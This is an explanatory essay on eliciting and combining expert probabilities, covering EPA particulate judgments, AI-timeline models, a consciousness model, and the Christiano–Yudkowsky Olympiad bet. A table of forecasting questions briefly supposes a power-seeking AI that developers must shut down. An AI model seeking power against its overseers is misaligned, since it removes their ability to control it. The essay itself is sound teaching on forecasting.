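The first row is correct. Leaving out the doubt overstates the benefit by about 10%, while counting the doubt twice understates the benefit by only 1.5%. Double counting would cause a larger error if the second group were more sceptical. EPA reported each expert's distribution separately, partly because 12 people chosen to cover a range of opinion are not a representative sample of scientists.

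These sums work for averages but not for medians. If the probability that the link is causal is 35%, there is a 65% chance that cleaner air saves nobody, so the median number of lives saved is zero, whatever the expert thinks the effect would be if the link were causal. At Expert G's 70%, the overall median is the 29th percentile of his distribution for lives saved if the link is causal. Multiplying either expert's median effect by his causal probability would give the wrong overall median.

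Analysts can also use percentiles to check whether experts who included their doubt about a causal link did so coherently. Expert H gave a 10% chance of no causal link, so his 5th percentile should be zero. If an expert is 99% sure of the link, including the doubt hardly changes his 5th percentile, so an analyst can't tell whether he included it or forgot it.

During the interviews, the team showed experts the result of a simulation that multiplied draws from their effect distribution by one or zero, with the causal probability as the chance of a one. The team later decided that this was not a suitable way to combine the judgments. EPA noted that the method assumes the causal probability and the effect distribution are independent. If the distribution is conditional on a causal link, however, the method follows from the law of total probability and needs no such assumption. But an expert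 may say he is assuming causality while some of his doubt about it remains in the distribution.

The doubt most likely to appear in both places is *confounding*, where something else that affects deaths, such as another pollutant, tends to rise and fall with fine particles. If another pollutant explains the whole pattern, particles don't kill, and if it explains only part, they kill fewer people than the studies suggest. Three invented experts start from a published effect of 1%.

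| | Causal link | Effect if causal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks another pollutant may explain everything | 70% | 1.0% | 0.70% |
| Thinks the same, but lowers the effect for it too | 70% | 0.7% | 0.49% |
| Thinks it may explain everything, and otherwise explains 30% | 70% | 0.7% | 0.49% |

The second and third experts give identical numbers, but only the second has made a mistake. The real Expert G gave a 70% chance of a causal link and also allowed for other pollutants when choosing his median effect, which is coherent if he reasoned like the third expert. Expert K worried about smoking and unregulated pollutants but did not lower his effect estimate for either, so an analyst who ignored his 35% would leave those concerns out entirely.

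An interviewer could detect the mistake by asking experts for their reasons. The EPA team already had experts write possible sources of bias on cards and rank them. It could also have asked them to sort the cards into reasons why particles might not kill anyone and reasons why they might kill fewer people than the studies suggest. An expert who wanted to put "other pollutants" in both piles would have to write two cards and explain how they differ.

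## Calculated forecasts weighted by people

A seismic logic tree needs experts only for the weights, because a computer works out what each model implies. Several AI forecasts similarly calculate an answer under each theory or set of assumptions, and people decide how much weight to give each answer. But people also choose many of the numbers that go into the calculations, so the judgment of what a model implies is not fully separate from the judgment of how likely it is.

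### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. Holden Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. As the research group Epoch AI explains, Cotra treated computing power as a key bottleneck. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, assumed that better algorithms would reduce that amount over time, and projected how much computation the largest AI project could afford each year. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible once that project can afford the computation required.

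Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra used six quantities from biology as guides. She called them anchors and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network about as powerful as the brain, learning from tasks that take seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with tasks that take hours or days | 30% |
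| Long horizon | The same, with tasks that take months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation that animals' nervous systems did in the course of evolution | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor greatly underestimates the computation required. This is narrower than an ordinary catch-all because it covers errors in only one direction, but she doesn't have to guess what an unspecified model would imply. If the requirement is far above every anchor, transformative AI won't arrive by any of the dates in question, so the 10% adds nothing to the probability that it arrives by then.

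Her median date was about 2050. The next table shows how to calculate a date from weights, using invented probabilities that give a median close to hers.

| Anchor and weight | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 5% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Short horizon, 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Medium horizon, 30% | 25% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Long horizon, 15% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 55% |
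| Genome, 10% | 30% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Evolution, 10% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Held back, 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | 27.5% | 45% | 59% | 68% |

Linear interpolation between the columns gives a median of 2054. Moving 20 percentage points of weight to the short-horizon anchor, half from the medium and half from the long, brings the median to 2048. Moving 15 points from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one pushes it back to 2059. The share of weight that Cotra held back matters just as much. The median would be 2050 if she had held back nothing and scaled up the other weights in proportion, and 2066 if she had held back 30%.

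These weights reflect uncertainty only about how much computation AI needs. All six anchors rely on the same projections of prices, budgets and algorithms, so a mistake in those projections would shift every row of the table in the same direction, whatever the weights.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful, for reasons he gave in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Bounds depend less on the weights than a median does. With the invented figures, the two shifts between horizons leave the chance of transformative AI by 2070 between 62% and 74%, and holding back 30% still leaves it above half.

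In 2022, Cotra moved her personal median from about 2050 to about 2040, giving several different kinds of reasons. She had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, which changed the weights. She treated scaled-up language models as a separate anchor, which added a model to the list. She also had in mind a lower bar for transformative AI, centred on automating AI research, which changed the outcome she was forecasting. The two medians alone don't show how much of the ten-year shift came from each change.

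### The AI Futures Project's models and forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, publishes both the output of its models and what its members believe. In April 2025, it released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research, along with two models of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. One model extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the skills that RE-Bench doesn't measure. In December 2025, the group published a new model, which also covers how fast AI improves after it automates coding.

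The forecasters give a range for each input, and a computer runs the model many times with values from those ranges. The median of the runs is the model's output. The group also reports the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which sometimes differs greatly from the median of the runs. Suppose AI needs two advances, and each is equally likely to take two, four or six years. With both set to four years, AI arrives in four years. But the chance that both are finished within four years is only 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the median of the runs is six years.

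The group's all-things-considered forecasts adjust their models' output for factors the models leave out. In 2025, Eli Lifland, who helped build the models, gave some weight to rules of thumb and alternative models, which on balance pointed to later dates. By January 2026, his median date for the automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after coding is automated, because it leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

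Lifland therefore puts the two milestones about three years closer together than the model does. A statement such as "I have 70% confidence in the model" would not convey this, because he thinks the model's predicted progress is too fast up to the first milestone and too slow after it.

When a forecast differs from a model's output, readers can't tell from the forecast how much credence the forecaster gives the model. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that AI will automate coding by 2032, and a forecaster says 40%. She might give the model an 80% credence and think there is no chance of automation by then if the model is wrong (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). Or she might give the model a 50% credence and think there is a 30% chance if it is wrong (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4). If somebody found a fatal error in the model, the first forecast would fall to zero and the second only to 30%. The AI Futures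 Project's written explanations help readers understand the adjustments, but the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

The year in the scenario's title is a third kind of figure. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the team still considered the scenario's timing among the most likely. The most likely year can be well before the median. For example, someone who gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 15%, 2028 13%, 2029 10% and 2030 8% considers 2027 the most likely year, but her median is 2030. Readers who took *AI 2027* as a forecast that AI would probably transform the world in 2027 assumed more confidence in the date than the team had.

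Critics have mostly attacked the models' structure. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that the 2025 models had very little empirical validation and criticized, among other things, their assumption that growth might be "superexponential", with each doubling of AI's task length taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. AI could then do tasks of any length within 50 months, whether it started with tasks of one second or one day. With a constant doubling time of five months, the same period allows only ten doublings. The choice of curve can therefore affect the forecast far more than any measurement of what AI can do today.

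Lifland agreed that more validation would be good, but thought it wasn't feasible for a model that included all the highly relevant factors. titotal also criticised using judgment, instead of a curve fitted to past scores, to estimate when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, and Lifland defended this. Judgment may well improve that estimate, but it makes the gap between the model's output and the final forecast harder to interpret, because a forecaster who doubts the trend could slow it down inside the model and then delay the final date for the same reason.

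The critique did have some effect. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts was 2033 in July 2025, after an update he attributed partly to corrections to the model. It moved to 2035 in November, when early results from the new model came in. A forecaster who updates this way treats the model as evidence, which is reasonable if the model is informative but circular if he chose its inputs to match what he already believed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, recommends that independent institutions test the core assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with what happens. Such tests would give outsiders a basis for their own credence in a model.

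### The Digital Consciousness Model

Events will eventually show how good a forecast of AI's arrival was, but they may never show whether an AI system is conscious. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely various systems are to have subjective experience according to 13 "stances". Some stances are scientific theories, such as Global Workspace Theory, which associates consciousness with a central store of information that the system broadcasts to its specialised parts. Others are informal views, such as that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Most of the researchers work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

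Every calculation starts from a prior probability of one in six that the system is conscious. Each stance specifies which of 20 general features, such as attention or biological similarity, count as evidence and how strongly. The researchers set these strengths after reading the literature and consulting specialists. They rated how rare each feature is among non-conscious systems and how much more common it is among conscious ones. When both ratings are "strong", the feature's probability in the model is about 11% for a non-conscious system and 75% for a conscious one.

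If a system has that feature, Bayes' rule raises the probability from one in six to

(1/6 × 0.75) / (1/6 × 0.75 + 5/6 × 0.11) = 57%

If the system lacks the feature, the probability falls to about 5%. The model treats the features as independent of one another, given whether the system is conscious. Shiller and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, because the model can count the same evidence twice when features are related.

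Nobody can observe most of these features directly, so the model estimates them from 206 more specific indicators, such as whether the system represents itself differently from other things. Sixteen experts answered at least some of the questions about language models of 2024, and two answered for chickens. The researchers supplied the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If the experts on average gave an indicator an 80% chance of being present, it was present in about 80% of several hundred runs.

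The table gives the median results, first for individual stances and then for all of them combined.

| System | Lowest and highest stance | Combined with equal weights | Combined with experts' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models of 2024 | 2% and 57% | 8% | 8% |
| Chickens | 20% and 82% | 47% | 49% |
| Humans | 60% and 96% | 85% | 85% |
| ELIZA | At most 3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The evidence raised the probability that language models are conscious on only four of the 13 stances. The models scored highest on the stance based on cognitive complexity, and lowest on one based on similarity to living organisms and one based on electromagnetic fields.

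The 85% figure for humans looks low because the researchers left out what people know from their own experience. They asked how likely an unfamiliar species would be to be conscious, given only these indicators. The results for individual stances are therefore not quite within-model probabilities in the ordinary sense. A supporter of Global Workspace Theory is certain that humans are conscious, but the model gives about 80% under that theory. When the researchers reduced their nine categories of strength to five, the figure fell to about 40%. The theory hadn't changed, so at least half of that 80% depended on how the researchers translated it into numbers.

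### How far the 8% depends on the weights

To weight the stances, Shiller and colleagues asked 13 experts on consciousness to rate the plausibility of each from 0 to 10, then averaged the ratings and scaled the averages to add up to 100%. The stance focused on human-like information processing got the largest weight, 10.7%, and the one focused on electromagnetic fields got the smallest, 3.0%. Equal weights would have been 7.7% each.

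The experts' weights barely changed the results, because the four stances that favour consciousness in language models have 31% of the total weight if all stances count equally and 30% if the experts' average ratings set the weights. But two experts gave those four stances only about 15% of their total ratings, while another gave them 41%. Averaging cancelled out most of these differences, so the similar results are weak evidence that the choice of weights doesn't matter.

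A plausibility rating also isn't a probability. An expert who rates every stance 2 may think they are all probably wrong, while one who rates every stance 9 finds them all convincing. Both sets of ratings produce the same weights once they are scaled to add up to one. The researchers averaged the ratings before scaling them, so experts who gave higher ratings had more influence. One expert's ratings added up to 80 and another's to 33, so the first counted more than twice as much as the second.

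The combined 8% is the median of all the runs taken together, not a weighted average as in the law of total probability. The equally weighted average of the 13 stances' medians is higher. It must be at least 9%, because one stance gives 57%, three others give more than the starting value of 16.7%, and the remaining nine give at least about 2%. For chickens, the combined results form two clusters, one low and one high, and the median falls between them.

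The result depends more on the prior than on the weights. Shiller and colleagues calculate that the evidence on language models multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 0.43. A prior of one in six is odds of 0.2, so the updated odds are 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.086, a probability of about 8%. If the multiplier stayed the same, a prior of 10% would give 5%, a prior of 50% would give 30%, and a prior of 90% would give 79%. The researchers chose one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious.

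They have more confidence in the comparisons, namely that the evidence counts against consciousness in language models, much more heavily against it in ELIZA, and in favour of it in chickens. These held for every prior they tested, but averaging the stances doesn't guarantee that the evidence will point the same way whatever the prior. For example, the stance that gives language models 57% and one that gives them 2% average about 30% with equal weights, so the evidence seems to favour consciousness. With a prior of 50%, the same evidence would give 87% and 9%, for an average of 48%, and would seem to count slightly against it.

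Experts' views on theories may also have influenced their answers about the indicators. For example, one question asks whether the system consistently prefers some activities to others. An expert who thinks that only a conscious being can have preferences will probably say that a language model has none. Her view about consciousness then enters the calculation as if it were an observation, and again through her plausibility ratings if she takes part in both surveys. Indicators that are easier to observe would reduce this problem. So would comparing experts' answers with their prior opinions about machine consciousness, which Shiller and colleagues suggest for later work.

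The model has no catch-all for unlisted theories. The researchers considered adding an "Unknown Theory X", but didn't know what prior probability to give it or what it would imply about any system. They also thought that general stances could stand in for some undiscovered theories, since biological similarity to humans may be the best available sign of whatever property turns out to matter. That is a sensible reason to keep those stances, but it doesn't justify giving the list a total probability of 100%, since it leaves out panpsychism and several other existing views. If an expert holds back 20% for unlisted theories, and the listed ones average 10%, her overall probability could be from 8% to 28%.

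### Theories that no observation may settle

Researchers usually check a statistical model against cases they didn't use to build it, but nobody can do this for consciousness in other systems. Shiller and colleagues instead checked that the model gave sensible answers for humans, chickens and ELIZA, and that each stance gave a higher score where they expected one. These checks can expose gross mistakes, but they can't show which stance is right about language models, because the stances disagree most about the systems where common sense helps least.

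Human consciousness provides some evidence about the stances. One based on repeated processing of information gives humans a 60% probability of being conscious, and one based on biological similarity gives them 96%. If both start with equal weights, knowing that humans are conscious should change the weights to about 38% and 62%. But Shiller and colleagues attribute low human scores mainly to a lack of good indicators for some stances. Changing the weights could therefore penalise a stance because the questionnaire covered it badly.

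SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* reports that the philosopher Tom McClelland argues neither side in the debate over AI consciousness has evidence for its central claim. One side holds that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, even on silicon chips, while the other holds that consciousness needs the right biological processes in a living body. Every human brain has both the organisation and the biology, so studies of humans can't easily separate the two views. McClelland considers agnosticism the only justifiable position and thinks a workable test would require an intellectual revolution.

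It isn't obvious how an agnostic should fill in a table of weights. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how the stances are divided. Splitting the biological stance into three would lower the probability of consciousness in language models, much as adding a near-copy of a ground-motion model shifts the average hazard. An agnostic could instead report only the range from 2% to 57%, which would be enough for someone who thought even a 1% chance of consciousness called for precautions.

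McClelland warns that precautions can also be a mistake, because concern for a machine that feels nothing may leave less concern for animals that do suffer. He adds that consciousness alone isn't what matters ethically, since a system could perceive the world without anything feeling good or bad to it. The Digital Consciousness Model estimates the chance of any subjective experience, so anyone who wants the chance that a system can suffer has to multiply that estimate by a judgment of how likely a conscious system is to be able to suffer. If someone gives language models a 10% chance of being conscious, and a conscious language model a 30% chance of being able to suffer, the chance that a language model can suffer is 3%.

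### When the calculation may be wrong

A calculated probability can also be so small that its exact value hardly matters. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. By the law of total probability, the overall chance also includes a term for the case where the argument is flawed, and that term can be much larger.

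Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The overall chance is about a thousand times the report's one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though patients' lives may depend on the right one. Allowing for more careful work, Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations reasonable. At that rate, an argument with 20 such calculations has about a 2% chance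 of containing at least one mistake.

These figures are only rough guides to the reliability of a risk assessment, since many mistakes don't affect the conclusion. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, and the overall chance depends on it just as much. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall chance would be only about two in a billion. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument for safety still needs other grounds for thinking that the catastrophe might happen.

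Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it, but point out that when a calculation gives one in a billion, almost any alternative figure is higher. For a forecast in the middle of the range, the correction can go either way. They expect it to be tiny, changing 10% to perhaps 10.001%, but that assumes the argument is very reliable. Few people would be 99.9% confident in a model of AI timelines. If a model gives a 50% chance of some AI milestone by 2032, a forecaster who thinks the model is as likely to be wrong as right, and who would say 20% if it were wrong, has an overall forecast of 35%.

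Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by dividing it into a theory, a model based on the theory, and calculations with the model. Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate if the theory is adequate, and the calculations have a 98% chance of being correct. The argument then has a 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 96.9% chance of being sound. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, not literally true, so a simplified model can be very likely to be adequate.

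A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can greatly reduce the remaining risk. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall chance of catastrophe in the example falls to about two in a billion. But if both arguments rely on a theory that has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, both fail at least that often. The overall chance is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure, and further arguments based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

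## Observable events in place of models

Cotra could put weights on six anchors because each one led to a calculation. Most people who disagree about AI can't state their views precisely enough for other experts to weight them. For example, one person may expect steady progress and another sudden jumps. An elicitor can still ask both of them how likely it is that a specific event will happen within a few years. If their probabilities differ, the outcome will be evidence for one view over the other.

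### Bayes' rule in odds form

The strength of that evidence depends on how much the probabilities differ. For two views V₁ and V₂ and an event E,

P(V₁ | E) / P(V₂ | E) = P(V₁) / P(V₂) × P(E | V₁) / P(E | V₂)

The left side is the odds of the first view against the second after the event happens. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The second fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is the within-model probability of the event under the first view divided by that under the second. If the event doesn't happen, the same formula applies with the probabilities that it doesn't happen.

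The formula compares only two views, so it needs no catch-all, but it also can't show that both are wrong. If an event has a 2% chance under one view and a 1% chance under the other, observing it doubles the odds of the first view against the second, even though a third view that nobody mentioned may explain the event far better.

### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for an event of this kind. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% win gold medals.

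In February 2022, Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They forecast whether an AI could win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests under the same conditions.

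Yudkowsky and Christiano had not quite agreed on which event they were forecasting. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which might let a company attempt the 2025 problems months after the contest. Christiano said he would have given that version a probability of about 10%, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet.

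The difference turned out not to matter. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had fully solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. Google's result was enough by itself, and the Manifold market resolved to "yes" after Christiano confirmed it.

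Neither model solved Problem 6, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. His definition of "hardest" had already mattered in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, solved a Problem 6 that almost no students solved. Under Christiano's rule, the hardest problem was normally Problem 6, but it was Problem 3 if that was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and Problem 6 was algebra. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) explains that the 2024 problems fitted this exception and that AlphaProof failed Problem 3. AlphaProof also had several days to work instead of four and a half hours per session. Someone who remembered only the words "hardest problem" might have thought the event had already happened in 2024.

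If the probability of a gold medal was 8% under Christiano's view and 16% under Yudkowsky's, the likelihood ratio is 16/8 = 2, so the medal doubles the odds of Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. A failure would have multiplied those odds by 84/92 = 0.91. Christiano counted this in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit from a medal, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit from a failure.

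A doubling is modest evidence. Someone choosing only between these two views who started with even odds should now give Yudkowsky's view 67%, and someone who started at 10% should give it 18%. It would take seven independent results of the same strength to overcome starting odds of 100 to 1 against his view. Yudkowsky also thought the medal unlikely, at 16%.

### Two people or two views

The doubling also assumes that 8% and 16% are within-model probabilities. They probably aren't, because each man gave an all-things-considered forecast that included any doubt about his own view. Suppose a gold medal had a 4% chance if progress was gradual and a 24% chance if it was abrupt. Christiano would say 8% if his credence in gradual progress was 80%, since 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24 = 8. Yudkowsky would say 16% if his was 40%. A gold medal would then be six times as likely under abrupt progress as under gradual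 progress, so seeing one should raise Christiano's credence in abrupt progress from 20% to 60%.

The medal could also be much weaker evidence about AI than a ratio of 2 implies. Christiano's early figure was below 4%, and he raised it to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. That cut the ratio from 4 to 2, although he had learned nothing new about AI. He later wrote that this revision had little to do with AI forecasting and that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

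A reader objected that nobody should double Yudkowsky's weight because of one forecast that neither man had thought much about, and suggested raising it by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, whereas people wanted to know whose model was right.

The choice of event also makes the result harder to interpret. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky picked the forecast he most disagreed with, and a single forecast chosen that way is a poor sample of a person's views. Yudkowsky also named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could collect his winnings only when the end of the world was already near. They found no clear-cut disagreement of that kind that would be settled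 in time.

Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1/3 to 2/3, which implies he thought a medal was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as it would be otherwise. Given his 8% chance of a medal, his forecast if no AI won one should be (25 − 0.08 × 40) / 0.92 = 23.7%. He added that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. These statements are more useful than the bet for learning what he thought, because they connect the medal to the outcome people care about.

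### What the medals were evidence of

Before the contest, Epoch AI warned that medals were an unreliable measure, because the gold threshold depends only on how well the students do. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold, almost entirely by working mechanically through problems that required little creativity.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) then argued that, by chance, little could be learned from the 2025 problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates each problem's difficulty on a scale where 50 is "brutal". He rated five of the 2025 problems 25 or lower, which had happened only one other time since 2000, and the sixth 50. A Google model had already solved an American contest problem rated 30.

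An easy set of problems makes a gold medal more likely under both views, which weakens the evidence. If the chances under the two views were 50% and 60% once the problems were known, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* draws a very different lesson, because general-purpose language models won the medals without tools, whereas the 2024 system was more specialised. Christiano had mainly been concerned that a more traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year with a low threshold, and he had thought a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve hard combinatorics problems. The 2025 winners were not traditional provers, but they failed the one hard combinatorics problem. The event "AI wins gold" doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so a forecaster who wants to learn from it has to decide which details count.

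Some of the evidence had also arrived before July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes median forecasts for the year of the first AI gold medal, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 in July 2022 and to 2026 by July 2024. One reader of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) claimed that the result was no update for anyone paying attention, but another pointed out that the Manifold market had been at about 40% beforehand. Even so, someone who had already revised their views as AI improved would count much of the same progress twice by applying the full ratio of 2 on the day of the announcement.

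### Events that might bring two groups together

Christiano and Yudkowsky found their event in conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events systematically in the adversarial collaboration described earlier, which it reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The participants' median forecasts of catastrophe ended at 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. According to Molly, the institute asked participants many conditional questions about the same final outcome, then compared which events mattered most to which participants.

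A single event can close little of such a large gap unless the sceptic thinks beforehand that it is almost impossible. A sceptic at 0.12% who gives an event a 10% chance can't coherently go above 1.2% if it happens, because 10% of 1.2% is already her whole 0.12% forecast. The event would therefore move her at most about one point towards a worried participant 20 points away.

If the two sides agree on how likely an event is, and the worried participant would remain the more worried one whether or not it happens, they can't expect the outcome to narrow the gap between their forecasts on average. By the law of total probability, each person's current forecast is the probability-weighted average of their forecasts after each outcome. Both use the same weights, so the current gap is the weighted average of the two possible later gaps. If one outcome would narrow the gap, the other must widen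 it.

An event can narrow the gap on average only if they disagree about its probability. The next table shows two hypothetical participants.

| | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 1.45% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

Their forecasts are now 19.9 points apart. If the event happens, the gap grows to 28.6 points, and if it doesn't, it shrinks to about 10. The sceptic is nearly sure it won't happen, so she expects an average gap of 10.9 points. The worried participant expects 19.3. Each expects the other's forecast to change more. Any estimate of how much an event will narrow the gap therefore depends on whose probability for the event the researcher uses.

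### Interviewing experts to find better questions

The institute also tested whether expert interviews could produce more informative events than those already on forecasting sites. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports work done between May 2022 and October 2023, so its rankings reflect views of AI at that time. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named events that would greatly change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

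The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight people (seven official superforecasters and one with a similar record) then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen.

From those numbers, the researchers calculated the *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether the event happened. An event that would change her mind completely scores low if she thinks it will almost certainly never happen. Molly gives one version of the measure, called mutual information. For an event C and an outcome U, it is the average, over C happening and not happening, of

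q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

where p is the forecaster's present probability for U and q is her probability once she knows about C. Dividing this average by its value for an event that would settle the outcome gives a percentage of the maximum.

Experts A and B from the opening example both give mass unemployment a 20% chance, but finding out whether AI progress is fast is worth 48% of the maximum to Expert A and only 5% to Expert B.

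Because Molly accepts incoherent answers, the formula can give an irrelevant event a positive score. Suppose an expert first says 10% and then, after more thought, says 13% whether or not the event happens. The event has no bearing on the outcome, but it scores 1.4% of the maximum.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table gives the average scores of the top five from each source, as a percentage of the maximum.

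| From the interviews | Score | From the platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34 | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28 |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or services | 3.55 | A long-standing bet on the Turing test | 0.27 |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68 | Brain emulation | 0.23 |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI | 1.59 | Parity between human and machine intelligence | 0.14 |
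| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37 | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13 |

Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For questions settled between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The nine-fold result rests on eight people's answers, and they had to judge very small probabilities quickly. The comparison also favours the interviews, since the interviewers asked for events that bear on extinction, while the platform questions were popular for other reasons, often because the events matter in themselves. Even the best question was worth only about 6% of what a forecaster would gain by learning the outcome itself.

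The scores are also predictions about the forecasters' own future opinions. The Princeton students in Zhao and colleagues' experiment changed their opinions less when they supposed an election result than when they learned it, so real events may change minds more than the forecasters' answers imply. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when questions begin to resolve in 2030.

The best event also depends on who is asked. The superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harms, while the experts preferred ones about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions. All the experts were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't show whether opinion or training caused the difference.

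### Asking experts for the structure

A ranked list of events doesn't show how the events are related, which a forecaster needs to know when several happen. If two events each double the odds of a view, together they quadruple the odds only if they are independent under each view. Google's and OpenAI's gold medals clearly weren't independent, since both models took the same easy test in the same week and solved the same five problems.

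A complete description of ten yes-or-no events and one yes-or-no outcome needs 2,047 probabilities. *Conditional Trees* asks three questions about each event, which yields only 30. But if all eleven depend solely on whether AI progress is fast, a complete description needs just 23 numbers: one model credence and two within-model probabilities for each of the eleven. An expert who can describe such a structure saves the elicitor many questions, though the structure is also a claim about the world that other experts may reject.

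The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to record structures of this kind in the early 2020s. Its researchers built a software model in which nodes represented hypotheses or points of dispute, links represented their effects on one another, and the output was the likelihood of various failures. They wanted experts to correct the structure before supplying numbers, but first had to find out whether the experts used terms in the same way. A forecast of when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is of little use if respondents define the term differently or reject it.

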